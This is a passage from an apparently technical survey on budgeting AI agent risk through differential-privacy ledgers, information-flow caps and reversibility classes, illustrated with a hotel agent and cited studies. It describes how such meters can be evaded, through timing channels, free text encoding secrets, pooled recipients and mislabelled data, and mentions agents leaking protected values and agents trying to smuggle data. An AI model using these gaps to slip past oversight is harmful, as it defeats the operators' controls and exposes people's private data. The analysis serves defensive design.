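Suppose the software chooses between only two views, with ε = 0.667 and Δu = 1. For a user with diabetes, the blood-sugar view scores 1 and the generic view scores 0. For a user without diabetes, the scores are reversed. The software picks the blood-sugar view 58% of the time for the first user and 42% of the time for the second, so one answer is only weak evidence of the diagnosis.

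For each protected attribute, such as diabetes or debt, the operator lists every memory that might reveal it. Two memory stores are neighbours if they differ only in memories on that list. Each attribute has its own ledger and cap. A memory about buying cheap low-sugar food might reveal both attributes, so a selection that reads it adds ε to both ledgers. If that would take either ledger over its cap, the software returns the generic view, which adds nothing.

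Kim and colleagues prove that the whole conversation then satisfies pure differential privacy for each attribute, with ε equal to the attribute's cap, no matter how the app adapts its questions. If two users differ in several attributes, the caps add. The proof requires that nothing the app can observe depends on raw memory in any other way, and that the software decides which memories to read without looking at their contents. Agents commonly search their memory by content, which the theorem doesn't cover.

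The researchers tested the design on 320 pairs of synthetic memory stores that differed in one protected attribute, asking the same 16 questions of both stores in a pair. They trained a classifier to tell from the answers which store had the attribute. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random transcript with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier reached 0.842 when the model was given the raw memories and 0.490 under the new design with a cap of 2. The new design scored nearly as well on appropriate personalisation (0.506, against 0.521 with raw memories and 0.426 with only generic views), and the overall quality of its answers was higher.

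The cap of 2 allowed three selections per attribute at 0.667 each. In another mode, the software spread the same budget over all the expected selections. That raised the personalisation score to 0.559 but also increased unwarranted personalisation for users without the attribute from 0.119 to 0.175.

Kim and colleagues also removed the safeguards one at a time.

| Version | Bound on privacy loss | Classifier's AUC |
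|---|---|---|
| Full design, cap of 2 | 2.0 | 0.490 |
| Charges only one of the affected attributes | 4.0 | 0.554 |
| No cap | 5.33 | 0.599 |
| Always picks the highest-scoring view | None | 0.754 |

In the second row, the faulty ledger still showed 2.0. An operator who relied on it would have seen nothing wrong.

A classifier score near 0.5 is reassuring, but it measures only one attack. The theorem covers every attack, but its guarantee is weaker. At a cap of 2, a 10% suspicion that someone has diabetes could still rise to 45%. At a cap of 8, the theorem allows the odds to change by a factor of almost 3,000, though the classifier scored only 0.608.

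### Retries, actions and whole sessions

A personal agent may use the same secret in several ways in one session. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, work through the case of an agent whose user can't attend evening appointments. The agent uses private records to revise its own prompt, selects the best version, and then reads its memory to book an appointment. If it may make at most K private calls at (ε₀, δ₀) each, selecting a prompt costs ε_v and the memory cap is B, the total is

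$$\big(K\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_v+B,\ K\delta_0\big).$$

K must count every call, including retries and rejected attempts, because those also used the private records. With ten calls at 0.1 each, 0.5 for selection and a memory cap of 2, the total ε is 3.5.

This total covers the agent's later requests only if they depend on nothing but the protected outputs and public information. Suppose the agent instead looks at the raw records when it chooses a time, always requesting the evening for users who can attend then and never for users who can't. One request then reveals the constraint completely, and the guarantee fails (δ would have to be 1). To keep the constraint private, the agent has to give up some useful evening bookings. The user also can't undo earlier disclosures by changing their mind, since, as Lin and colleagues write, "Renewed consent does not reset past privacy loss."

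These are calculations on paper, not tests of a complete agent. Lahjouji and Colaco say that accounting across a whole session, rather than per query, is an open problem. DP-MemView solves it for one narrow interface, where every private selection has a known ε. In an ordinary session, an agent might run a database query, pass an access check, search some documents and message another agent. Some of those steps have no ε, and no accepted method combines their protections into one guarantee.

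### Groups, shared secrets and free text

On the hotel's example day, only the 30 answers have a clear charge in ε. The deletion uses none of the privacy budget because it reveals nothing. The 400 lookups also use none while the data stays with the agent, but any message the agent later bases on them needs its own charge.

Even for the answers, the choice of neighbours determines whom the budget protects. If the hotel stores each stay as a separate row, a guest with 12 stays has 12 rows. When a fact affects k records, ε becomes kε, as Lin and colleagues explain, so the day's 3.0 becomes 36 for that guest. The hotel can instead define neighbours as tables that differ in all of one guest's rows, but it must then add much more noise. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues on synthetic user profiles at ε = 16, widening the protection from one label to 16 reduced a preference model's accuracy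 from 79.1% to 57.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

An operator can also easily game the unit by defining neighbours narrowly to report a low ε, for instance by leaving a revealing memory off the list for diabetes. The theorem still holds, but it no longer protects the diagnosis.

Differential privacy gives little protection to facts about groups. Suppose 40 lawyers from one firm book rooms in a small town, and an analyst who sees the jump in bookings guesses that a takeover is coming. Noise of about 10 hides one lawyer but not 40. Differential privacy also doesn't limit what an analyst can infer about a person from data about similar people. If the answers show that nearly everyone at a conference has the same illness, the analyst learns that each attendee probably has it, and would have learned this even if that attendee's record had been missing.

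Some secrets do not belong to any single record. The chain's plan to close a hotel might appear nowhere in the guest table, or it might have left slight traces in thousands of bookings. In either case, a guarantee about changing one guest's record does not hide the plan. Lin and colleagues point to Pufferfish, a related framework that compares alternative secrets directly. But Pufferfish needs an explicit model of how the data is correlated, and its guarantees add up only under further conditions, so it loses much of what made ε attractive as a unit.

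Differential privacy is even harder to apply to free text, because it isn't obvious whether neighbouring versions of an email history should differ in a word, a message or every mention of a fact. Adding noise to a booking confirmation would also do harm, because the confirmation has to state the right name and date. Without noise, its ε is infinite, even though sending guests their own details harms nobody. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the text depend only on a public view, but a confirmation can't be written that way. The hotel therefore needs another measure for its 60 emails, such as the number of bits or fields they disclose.

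### Recipients who pool their answers

Suppose the hotel gives five analysts a budget of 3.0 each. Nobody exceeds it, but if they share their answers, the total is 15, and the bound on how far the odds can move rises from a factor of 20 to over 3 million. If they all ask the same question and the software draws fresh noise each time, they can also remove much of the noise by averaging the answers. With 100 recipients, the average has a tenth of the original noise. Lahjouji and Colaco describe the same danger among cooperating agents, where harmless pieces of information become revealing once several agents combine them.

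The software can store each noisy answer and return it whenever the question recurs, which adds nothing to the loss, but rewording the question may defeat this. Keeping one ledger for the data instead of one for each recipient is more reliable. The filters of Rogers and colleagues then work unchanged, because their guarantee holds against any adversary, including several analysts working together. To stop one busy analyst from using up the whole budget, the hotel can divide the 3.0 into five shares of 0.6, each enough for six answers at 0.1. Even if the analysts pool their answers, the total loss stays within the cap because the shares add up to 3.0.

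This works only within one organisation. A booking website may hold records of the same stays and publish statistics under its own budget, and the guest's total privacy loss is then bounded only by the sum of the two budgets. Tang and colleagues mention a proposal for a public "Epsilon Registry", which would at least let someone add up the budgets.

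## Disclosure measured in bits, nats and fields

Differential privacy doesn't hide the hotel chain's plan to close a hotel, because the plan isn't a fact about any one guest. A more general safeguard caps how much information of any kind can cross a boundary, such as the one between the chain's systems and the outside analyst. The same cap covers the closure plan, a door code and a guest's diagnosis, and nobody has to define neighbouring datasets. Researchers call the study of such limits quantitative information flow.

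### Why a choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits

If X takes the value x with probability pₓ, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p_x \log_2 p_x.$$

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a value before seeing it. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among 16 equally likely options has 4. Using the natural logarithm instead of the base-2 logarithm gives entropy in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A random six-digit code has 19.9 bits, or 13.8 nats.

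What a message Y reveals on average about a secret X is their mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

The second term is the uncertainty about the message that remains once the secret is known, which *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes as the noise in the channel. It can't be negative, and a message with N possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ N, so

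$$I(X;Y) \le H(Y) \le \log_2 N.$$

A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, however much the sender has read. An agent may have read all 400 guest records, but if it can only pick one of 16 answers, the analyst receives at most 4 bits. Capacities add, so 30 such answers carry at most 120 bits, since they form one of 16³⁰ (or 2¹²⁰) possible sequences. This holds even if the analyst adapts each question to earlier answers. As with differential privacy, later calculations on the answers reveal nothing more about the records.

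The number of possible messages also limits how much a message can help a recipient guess a secret. With N possible messages, the recipient has at most N different best guesses, so the chance of being right is at most N times what it was before. One answer from 16 options raises the chance of guessing a six-digit code from one in a million to at most 16 in a million, and two answers raise it to at most 256 in a million. After five answers, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the chance of guessing the code. The day's 120 bits could carry six such codes.

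### Pricing the answers and emails

Each answer counts as 4 bits only if software limits the analyst to 16 options. An exact count between 0 and 4,200 has 4,201 possible values, or 12 bits. Rounding it to one of 16 ranges reduces that to 4 bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* places a fixed filter after the model, so the output can take at most one value outside the approved list, such as a refusal. With 17 possible outcomes per answer, the day's answers use 122.6 bits.

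The charge for the 60 emails depends far more on how the software constrains them.

| What the agent may write | Bits per email | Bits for 60 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Free text of exactly 1,000 bytes | 8,000 | 480,000 |
| A fixed template with one of 10,000 names, 365 dates and 200 rooms | 29.4 | 1,766 |
| One of 16 fixed notices | 4 | 240 |

The first two rules count different amounts against the budget for the same booking confirmation, because capacity covers every message the agent could have sent, including 1,000 bytes of encoded guest records. Capacity is usually far above what leaks, since most emails are largely greetings and standard terms and most agents aren't trying to smuggle anything. But the bound holds even against an agent that is trying.

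The day's other actions cost 0 bits unless an outsider can see their effects, for instance on a public booking page.

### Metering every boundary

Free text uses up so much of a budget measured in bits that it helps to count what the agent has read as well as what it sends. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system for running agents and includes a design for an information ledger. The implemented version doesn't include the ledger, so there are no measurements of how the ledger performs.

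In the design, data carries a label such as "payroll". For each label K, the ledger keeps two totals: the bytes of K that have entered the agent's state, and the bytes the agent has sent since reading any of K. The bound is

$$\text{leak}(K) \le \min(\text{bytes of } K \text{ in},\ \text{bytes out}).$$

An agent can't reveal more payroll data than it has read, or more than it sends. Every outgoing byte counts in full against payroll and every other label the agent has read, because the byte could encode data from any of them. If an agent has read 64 non-public bytes and sends two 50-byte requests, it can reveal at most 64 bytes. Taking the minimum for each request separately and adding the results would give 100, which is needlessly high.

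Suppose the hotel agent reads a 200-byte note about the planned closure and then sends its 60 emails. At most 200 bytes of the plan can leave, although the emails total 60,000 bytes. The guest records are less well protected, because the 400 lookups bring in 200,000 bytes at 500 bytes each. That is more than the emails can hold, so the bound for guest data stays at 60,000 bytes, or 480,000 bits.

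The bound holds only if the ledger meters every route by which information enters or leaves. Eisenach and colleagues therefore put the meter in the software that handles files, networks and messages between agents, so that it covers a new tool as soon as someone registers it. They treat outside data that matches no labelling rule as non-public and always count it against the budget.

They also describe a way to make the bound much tighter by splitting the work between two agents. A private agent reads the secrets and has no network access, while a public agent has network access and no secrets. If the private agent sends one message of a fixed k bytes, at most 8k bits can leave, no matter how many web pages the public agent then fetches. The private agent can reveal even less by choosing from a menu that the public agent has written, since a choice among 256 options takes only one byte.

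The options must not contain secrets, or the ledger has to count their text too. The length, timing and number of messages must also be fixed, since variation in any of them carries information.

### Charging each token as the model chooses it

A charge can also depend on how far private information changes what a model writes. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a small model on a user's device that reads a private document and works with a stronger model in the cloud. The cloud model receives only what the user has approved, such as the question.

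They first found that private data can leak through drafted text as well as through the answer. In a common technique called speculative decoding, the small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model in the cloud accepts or rejects them. If asked whether the user can afford a transfer, the small model might draft a sentence stating the bank balance. The large model rejects it and gives a vague answer, but the server has already received the balance. The researchers hid a random six-digit code in documents and asked for it in 48 sessions. With speculative decoding, the code never appeared in an answer, but all six digits reached the cloud in 5 sessions.

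Their own protocol sends the cloud only the answer written so far. The content of these messages therefore reveals nothing beyond the approved information and the answer, and a ledger on the device limits what the answer reveals. The protocol works as follows for each token.

1. The cloud model returns probabilities for the next token. The device turns these into a reference distribution p, which doesn't depend on the private document.
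2. The device gives each possible token x a score s(x) for how strongly the private document supports it, and forms a new distribution μ(x) proportional to p(x)e^{λs(x)}. The weight λ runs from 0 (ignore the document) to 1.
3. The charge in nats is the divergence of the new distribution from the reference,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,p)=\sum_x \mu(x)\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{p(x)}.$$

4. The ledger picks the largest λ whose charge fits the remaining budget, subtracts the charge, and the device draws the token from μ.

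Tokens that the cloud model would have chosen anyway use almost none of the disclosure budget, while private figures use a lot. On maths problems with hidden numbers, numerals made up 16% of the tokens and 30% of the budget used for the smaller of two device models.

If the total stays within β nats, the chance r of guessing a secret with m equally likely values satisfies

$$r\ln(rm)+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-1/m}\ \le\ \beta.$$

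For a six-digit code and a budget of 4 nats, r is at most 0.34. A choice among about 55 options also has a capacity of 4 nats, but it would allow a guess to succeed at most 55 times in a million. The bound on r is much higher because the divergence is an average over the tokens that the device might choose. A device that reveals the whole code a third of the time, and nothing otherwise, uses about 4 nats. A limit on an average allows this, as did the limit on the expected total in the robot experiments. Yuan and colleagues offer stricter divergences that limit the tail, but these make the answers less useful.

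Keeping the chance of a correct guess to one in a thousand requires a budget of 0.006 nats, which leaves almost no room to use the document. Charges also add up across answers. Four answers at 4 nats each total 16 nats, more than the 13.8 nats in the code, so the bound no longer limits the chance of a correct guess. The ledger therefore has to keep a running total for the document across answers.

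The budgets also lowered accuracy. In a single run on the maths problems, the system solved about 1% with a limit of 16 nats per answer, 6% with 32, 49% with 64 and 75% with no limit. A different design solved 69% without any leakage budget. The cloud model wrote a program for the problem with placeholders for the numbers, and the device ran it offline on the real ones. For tasks that allow it, moving the private step onto the device seems better than disclosing private data within a budget.

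The bound again allowed much more than actually leaked. With no limit, the code appeared in 46 of 48 answers that should have contained it. With a limit of 16 nats, it never appeared, although 16 nats is enough to reveal it in full.

### A budget for each file

Fields are a cruder unit than bits or nats but easier to use. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a cloud model plan work on private files without seeing their contents. Software on the user's side describes each file in a record with fixed fields, and each field has a weight.

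| Field | Charge |
|---|---|
| Type of file | 0.5 |
| Role, such as "payment module" | 2 |
| Each tag for what the file contains | 1 |
| Each tag for what it can be used for | 0.5 |
| Age category | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | 1 |
| Each link to another file | 3 |

Each file has its own budget. If the software discloses every field of a requirements document with three content tags and two usage tags, that counts as 8 against the budget, or 11 if the document also has one link. Repeating a field adds nothing to the total, and the software withholds any new field that would push the total over the budget.

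The weights reflect how easily a combination of fields can identify a file. Yu and colleagues tested this by having a simulated attacker match records to a pool of 15 candidate files. The attacker was right 33.5% of the time when it knew only the type, 78.6% when it also knew the role, and 94.1% when it knew all the disclosed fields. They ran this test without the budget, so it does not measure how well the budget prevents identification.

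The researchers also compared separate tasks with one long session in which the charges carried over. They scored plans from 0 to 1 by how well the approved steps matched the expected ones.

| | Separate tasks | One session of 58 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan quality, coding | 0.753 | 0.520 |
| Plan quality, data pipelines | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Plan quality, all tasks | 0.773 | 0.767 |
| Share of the budget used | 61% | 100% |

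The budgets ran out in all ten domains, and the software excluded eight files entirely. Scores fell most on coding and data-pipeline tasks because they kept returning to the same files. The overall score barely changed, but only because document and security tasks improved, so the average alone would not show the large fall in coding. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to records that remained available from earlier tasks. No raw passwords or personal details reached the cloud in either mode, because the records had no field that could hold them.

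The weights are judgments, and Yu and colleagues don't present the budget as a full information-theoretic guarantee. Their proofs about linking files across sessions and adding up charges require each field's weight to be at least the natural logarithm of the number of values that can distinguish files in that field. The design has six file types, so if all six occur, the weight for file type should be at least ln 6, or about 1.79, but the prototype charges 0.5. The total is therefore not in nats, and a budget of 8 may allow far more identification than it appears to.

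### One bit can reveal a diagnosis

None of these measures accounts for what the information means. If the analyst asks whether the guest in room 214 has diabetes, a truthful yes counts as 1 bit, while a 1,000-byte email about breakfast counts as 8,000. The bound on guessing doesn't prevent this disclosure either, because one bit is enough to reveal a secret with two possible values. Any budget large enough to allow useful answers would also allow this one.

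Answering a question that already contains the secret uses especially little of a disclosure budget. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested groups of agents that hold protected values. Requests for confirmation led to a disclosure in 25.9% of turns, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of request. Of 970 runs of up to 20 turns, 311 disclosed a protected value, 188 of them by the third turn. By then, the agents would have used almost none of a budget sized for a whole day.

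Quantitative information flow partly addresses this with gain functions, which assign a value to each correct or partly correct guess an attacker could make, based on its worth to the attacker. An operator could assign a high value to a diagnosis and a low one to a breakfast order. But the calculation also depends on the attacker's prior beliefs, so a ledger that tracks one session can produce odd results.

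Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, discuss a secret that is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. If a program's output rules out 00, the attacker learns the first digit but now considers 10 and 11 equally likely, so the entropy rises from 0.67 to 1 bit. Subtracting the new entropy from the old gives a leakage of −0.33 bits, and a ledger using this measure would increase the remaining budget after a leak. Soares and colleagues instead evaluate the attacker's old and new guesses using what the output revealed. The old guess, 00, now has no chance of being right and the new one has a chance of 1/2, so the leakage is positive. A ledger based on capacity avoids the problem because the amounts it deducts are never negative and don't require a prior.

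Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a disclosure can violate privacy without leaking anything in the information-theoretic sense, if otherwise appropriate data goes to the wrong recipient or serves the wrong purpose. For example, a booking confirmation counts as the same number of bits whether it goes to the guest or to the guest's employer.

### Secrets inferred from other records

Withholding a fact doesn't help much if other disclosures imply it. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of a company where one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has purchase records and a third has insurance claims. Their three answers could fit in one line of an email, but together they suggest that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one.

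The researchers built 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one, and gave the attacker a correct plan for what to ask. The attacker succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases when the agents only reasoned about each request. When the agents shared their histories and any one could veto an answer, they blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive requests and still completed 66% to 70% of harmless tasks. That defence depends on the agents' judgment about what the answers mean when combined, which a count of bits can't provide.

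L3M's labels have the same weakness. If the company labels purchases as "sales" and only medical files as "health", an agent that has read the purchases but no medical files has a health total of zero. That total is correct, but the agent can still reveal John's suspected condition. The bound on each label holds only if data under other labels doesn't reveal the same secret.

### Channels outside the meter

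An observer can learn from more than the text of a message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tracks which data may reach which recipient, and ranks types of output by how much information they can carry, from yes/no answers to free text. Its guarantee covers direct flows of data, but someone who sees the order of an agent's tool calls may still infer something from the agent's decisions. The paper's model of the system also leaves out timing and network packet length. Yuan and colleagues exclude timing too.

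On the example day, such a channel could carry more information than the answers. If the agent can send each answer in any of 60 seconds, and the analyst can tell the seconds apart, the choice of second carries up to 5.9 bits. Over 30 answers, that adds up to 177 bits to the 120 in the ledger. The software could close this channel by releasing every answer exactly one minute after its question, provided the agent always finishes within the minute.

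## Reversibility scores

A reversibility score depends on whether someone can undo an action. Deleting the only copy of a folder, the hotel agent's worst action, therefore uses a lot of the budget, while editing a backed-up row uses little. Disclosure budgets don't count the deletion at all.

### Restoring, compensating and going back

The clearest definition comes from automated planning, a field in which software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Write a[s] for the state that results from taking action a in state s. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action uniformly reversible over a set of states S if some sequence of actions π satisfies

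$$\pi[a[s]] = s$$

for every s in S where the agent can take a. "Uniformly" means that the same sequence has to work every time.

Whether an action counts as reversible depends on the choice of S. Suppose the hotel agent adds a "late checkout" tag to a booking. Removing the tag restores the booking if the tag wasn't there before. If it was already there, adding it changed nothing, and removing it would delete a guest's earlier request. The action is therefore reversible if S contains only bookings without the tag, but not if S contains all bookings, unless the software recorded whether the tag was already there.

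Some actions can be undone, but only at a high cost. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) give the example of a shopping agent that places an order and then wants the item back in its cart. Before the order ships, the agent can cancel, search and add the item again, which costs 1 per step, or 3 in total. After shipping, it must return the item instead of canceling, which costs 10 and brings the total to 12. But the item may sell out before the agent can add it again, forcing another search. This can happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. Of 1,871 actions from planning benchmarks, they found undo plans with a bounded worst-case cost for 383, and only plans with an unbounded one for another 506. A ledger that reserves the maximum charge before each action would have no maximum to reserve for undoing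 those 506.

Many real actions can only be compensated for, not fully undone. Cancelling a flight may incur a fee, and correcting a mistaken email doesn't make its readers forget it. Compensation leads to a state that is different from the original but that the people affected are willing to accept.

Restoring the starting state can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this with text files by making one edit to represent an agent's mistake, then another in a separate paragraph to represent a colleague's later work. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy of the file brought back the original exactly but erased the colleague's paragraph. A merge that compared the saved copy with both edits removed only the agent's. When both edits changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Similarly, deleting a table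 that the agent had created returned a database to its initial contents but also destroyed a row that someone had since added.

These destructive undos succeed by the planning definition because they reach the earlier state s. The definition works well when the agent is the only one changing anything. But in a shared office system, a good undo must remove the agent's change and keep everyone else's.

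Researchers have also trained software to estimate reversibility. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a second policy to return the system to its starting state, and blocks any action after which that policy's expected success is too low. A later method, which *Learning to Undo* (2025) credits to Grinsztajn, uses recorded runs to estimate how often one state comes after another. The estimate is near 1 if a deleted folder always comes after an intact one, which means the step is probably irreversible, and near 0.5 if two states come in either order equally often. Because the estimate depends on the recorded runs, a change that staff could easily have reversed but never did also looks irreversible. Recent systems for office agents mostly rely on written labels instead.

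### Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes. The last column applies their rules to the hotel's day.

| Class | Condition | Suggested policy | Example day |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | 400 lookups |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 120 edits, if all this holds |
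| R2, compensable | A known action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | None |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | None |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or anything else beyond recall | Never act alone | 60 emails, 30 answers, 1 deletion |

A call gets the class of its worst effect, and a call that the software doesn't recognise gets R4. The operator can lower an edit to R1 by having software save the earlier state first. If the save fails, the edit keeps its original class. A backup can't lower the class of a disclosure.

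Under this policy, staff would have to approve 91 of the day's 611 actions. If only staff can restore the database backups, the 120 edits also belong in R3, and the number rises to 211. Emails account for many of these approvals, and few hotels would want to approve every booking confirmation.

Only R2 gets a budget, which makes sense because undoing an R1 action costs little, and the cost of an R3 or R4 action has no known limit, so an operator couldn't add it up and compare it with a cap. If the hotel's agent booked taxis with a 10-dollar cancellation fee each, a budget of 200 dollars in fees would cover 20 bookings. The budget has no effect on the example day because none of the actions are in R2. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs without an R2 budget, so they didn't test it.

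In that replay, a version of the policy that also tracked what the agent had read would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacked runs with an identifiable harmful action. A simple rule of asking before every write would have caught 18. The policy caught the other 11 because it treated reading web pages as a possible leak. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the classes led to 1,904 requests for approval, about the same as the simple rule's 1,895.

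The accompanying registry labels 536 tools from 20 servers, with 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of those 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The comparison doesn't give an error rate for the registry, because the sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, and one author using AI suggestions isn't an independent judge.

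The breakdown by class is more worrying than the total. An agent may use tools labelled "restorable" first and report afterwards, but the review upheld only 1 of those 31 labels. It moved 15 of the tools to R2 and 15 to R3 or R4. It also moved 11 of the 18 tools originally labelled R2 to a higher class, where no budget is available.

### POLAR and the weakest step

POLAR (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a system built for small customer-service agents, looks for a way to undo a tool call before allowing it. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Each entry has a weight w between 0 and 1 for that person's confidence in it, and entries for compensation also have a loss weight ℓ.

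| How the effect can be reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | w |
| The effect is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | w(1 − ℓ) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It reaches someone outside the system, as an email does | 0 |

From these entries, POLAR assembles possible undo sequences. Each sequence π gets the score of its weakest step u,

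$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u),$$

and POLAR blocks the call if no sequence scores at least 0.80. If several do, it prefers the one with the smallest total loss. For example, rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number, so it counts as compensation. With w = 0.9 and ℓ = 0.1, the score is 0.81 and the call goes ahead. With ℓ = 0.2, the score is 0.72 and POLAR blocks it.

Taking the minimum is reasonable for a single undo sequence, since one missing step can make the recovery fail. But POLAR never runs the sequence or simulates its result, so a high score shows only that the written entries describe a way to recover.

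Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. Rewards ranged from 0 to 1.

| Domain | Models that improved | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecoms | 3 of 6 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

The four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 in reward on airline tasks, while the two strongest lost some. The single gain in retail disappears when the comparison uses only task attempts that finished without errors both with and without POLAR. Retail results probably suffered because POLAR blocked returns and exchanges, which have effects outside the system but are often what the customer wants. The hotel would have the same problem with its emails.

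Even the airline gains are hard to interpret. In an ablation, the researchers restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline entries contain none, so this version refused nearly every change. It gained 0.087 with the model Qwen3-8B, while the full system gained 0.080 in the same set of tests. The uncertainty ranges overlap and each version had its own baseline runs, so neither is clearly better. The gain may simply come from stopping a weak agent from changing bookings, whether or not the changes were reversible. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that reward doesn't measure prevented harm. Nobody independently labelled which blocked calls would have done damage.

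### A running total for military agents

POLAR judges each proposed change without keeping a balance for the day. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a running total for military agents such as surveillance drones. Each tool call a gets an irreversibility score ι(a) from 0 to 1. A read-only query scores 0 and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The score takes account of how far people can undo the change, how much it affects and how urgently they would have to act. After t calls the total is

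$$I_C(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\iota(a_j).$$

When the total reaches the budget set by the commander, the agent must pause until a human authorises it to continue. The agent must also show its planned calls and how much of the budget they would use, so the commander can step in earlier.

Sahoo illustrates the design with an imagined mission of eight drones. Each drone has a budget of 5.0, which adds up to 40, but the swarm shares a budget of only 25.0. If every drone used 3.2, each would be within its own limit, but the total of 25.6 would exceed the swarm's.

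The rule applies only once the total reaches the budget, so a drone at 4.9 may still take an action that scores 1, such as authorising the release of a weapon, and finish at 5.9.

Another part of the design makes the effective limit much tighter than the cap of 5.0. An overall control score equals the lowest of six measures, one of which is the share of the irreversibility budget that remains. If the score falls below 0.6, the drones may take only reversible actions. This happens as soon as a drone has used more than 2.0 of its budget.

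In the example mission, the remaining share of the budget falls to 71%, but the control score later recovers to 0.86, which is possible only if at least 86% of the budget is left. Since a running total can't go down, the commander must have topped up the budget, though Sahoo doesn't mention this. The design is untested, and Sahoo says its measures still need calibration.

### The reversibility ratio

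*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses reversibility to predict how well an agent can adapt when its user changes their mind halfway through a task. The paper divides actions into idempotent (which it uses to mean actions that leave the world unchanged), reversible, compensable and irreversible. The reversibility ratio ρ is the share of the agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible.

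If the hotel agent has one tool for each of its five kinds of action, only the lookup and edit tools qualify, so ρ is 0.4. An operator can calculate this ratio before the agent starts, which may help in choosing the agent's tools. But the ratio stays at 0.4 whether the agent deletes one folder or a hundred, so it can't serve as a budget.

The score can also be a poor forecast of how many actions can't be undone exactly. According to Zhai and colleagues, an agent that takes n actions should on average take at least (1 − ρ)n of this kind. For the hotel that would be at least 367 of 611 actions, but the emails, answers and deletion total only 91. The formula works if the agent uses all its tools equally often, but this agent mostly looks things up.

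The classes were more useful than the ratio. When a user's instructions changed, the researchers' software went back to just before the earliest action that both conflicted with the new instructions and couldn't be exactly undone. In tests with simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 3.17 and 11.41 for starting from scratch.

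### Adding up the example day

In this comparison of ways to combine scores, each backed-up edit has a charge of 0.05, each email and the deletion have a charge of 1, and each lookup has a charge of 0. The comparison leaves out the 30 answers, which count against a disclosure budget. The minimum and the product use recoverability, which is 1 minus the charge.

| | 120 edits | Edits and 60 emails | Edits, emails and the deletion |
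|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of charges | 6 | 66 | 67 |
| Lowest recoverability | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Product of recoverabilities | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum reversibility score doesn't work as a budget. It is the same for one edit as for 120, and it is zero after the first email, so the agent could then delete every folder in the chain without changing it.

If each undo has a 0.95 chance of working and the undos fail independently, the product is the chance that all 120 edits can be undone, which is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. Even if that figure is correct, it is a strange thing to cap, because an ordinary day's edits bring it close to zero and one email makes it exactly zero. Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum, but each email would then use up an infinite amount of the budget.

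The sum makes the most sense of the three. If each action's score is the probability that it is irreversible, the sum is the expected number of irreversible actions, even when the failures aren't independent. But the sum has the same weakness as a quota on writes, because the lost folder adds 1 to a total of 67, no more than a single email.

If the charges are only grades, with 0.05 meaning "fairly easy to undo", the sum has no such justification. It treats 20 edits as equal to one lost folder, which the person who chose 0.05 probably didn't intend.

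Expected totals also don't show whether losses would happen together. If all 120 rows depend on one backup system that has a 5% chance of failing, the expected number of lost edits is still 6, but the actual number is either 0 or 120. Mohammadi raises the related problem that one price alert can lead many agents in a fleet to make the same irreversible purchase at once.

A fixed charge per action is also wrong when one action makes another impossible to undo. Suppose the agent edits 120 rows, for a total of 6, and then deletes the backup. The ledger adds 1 and shows 7, but all 120 edits are now irreversible. The PocketOS deletion likewise removed the newest backups. To keep the total correct, the ledger would have to raise the charges for earlier actions whenever they can no longer be undone.

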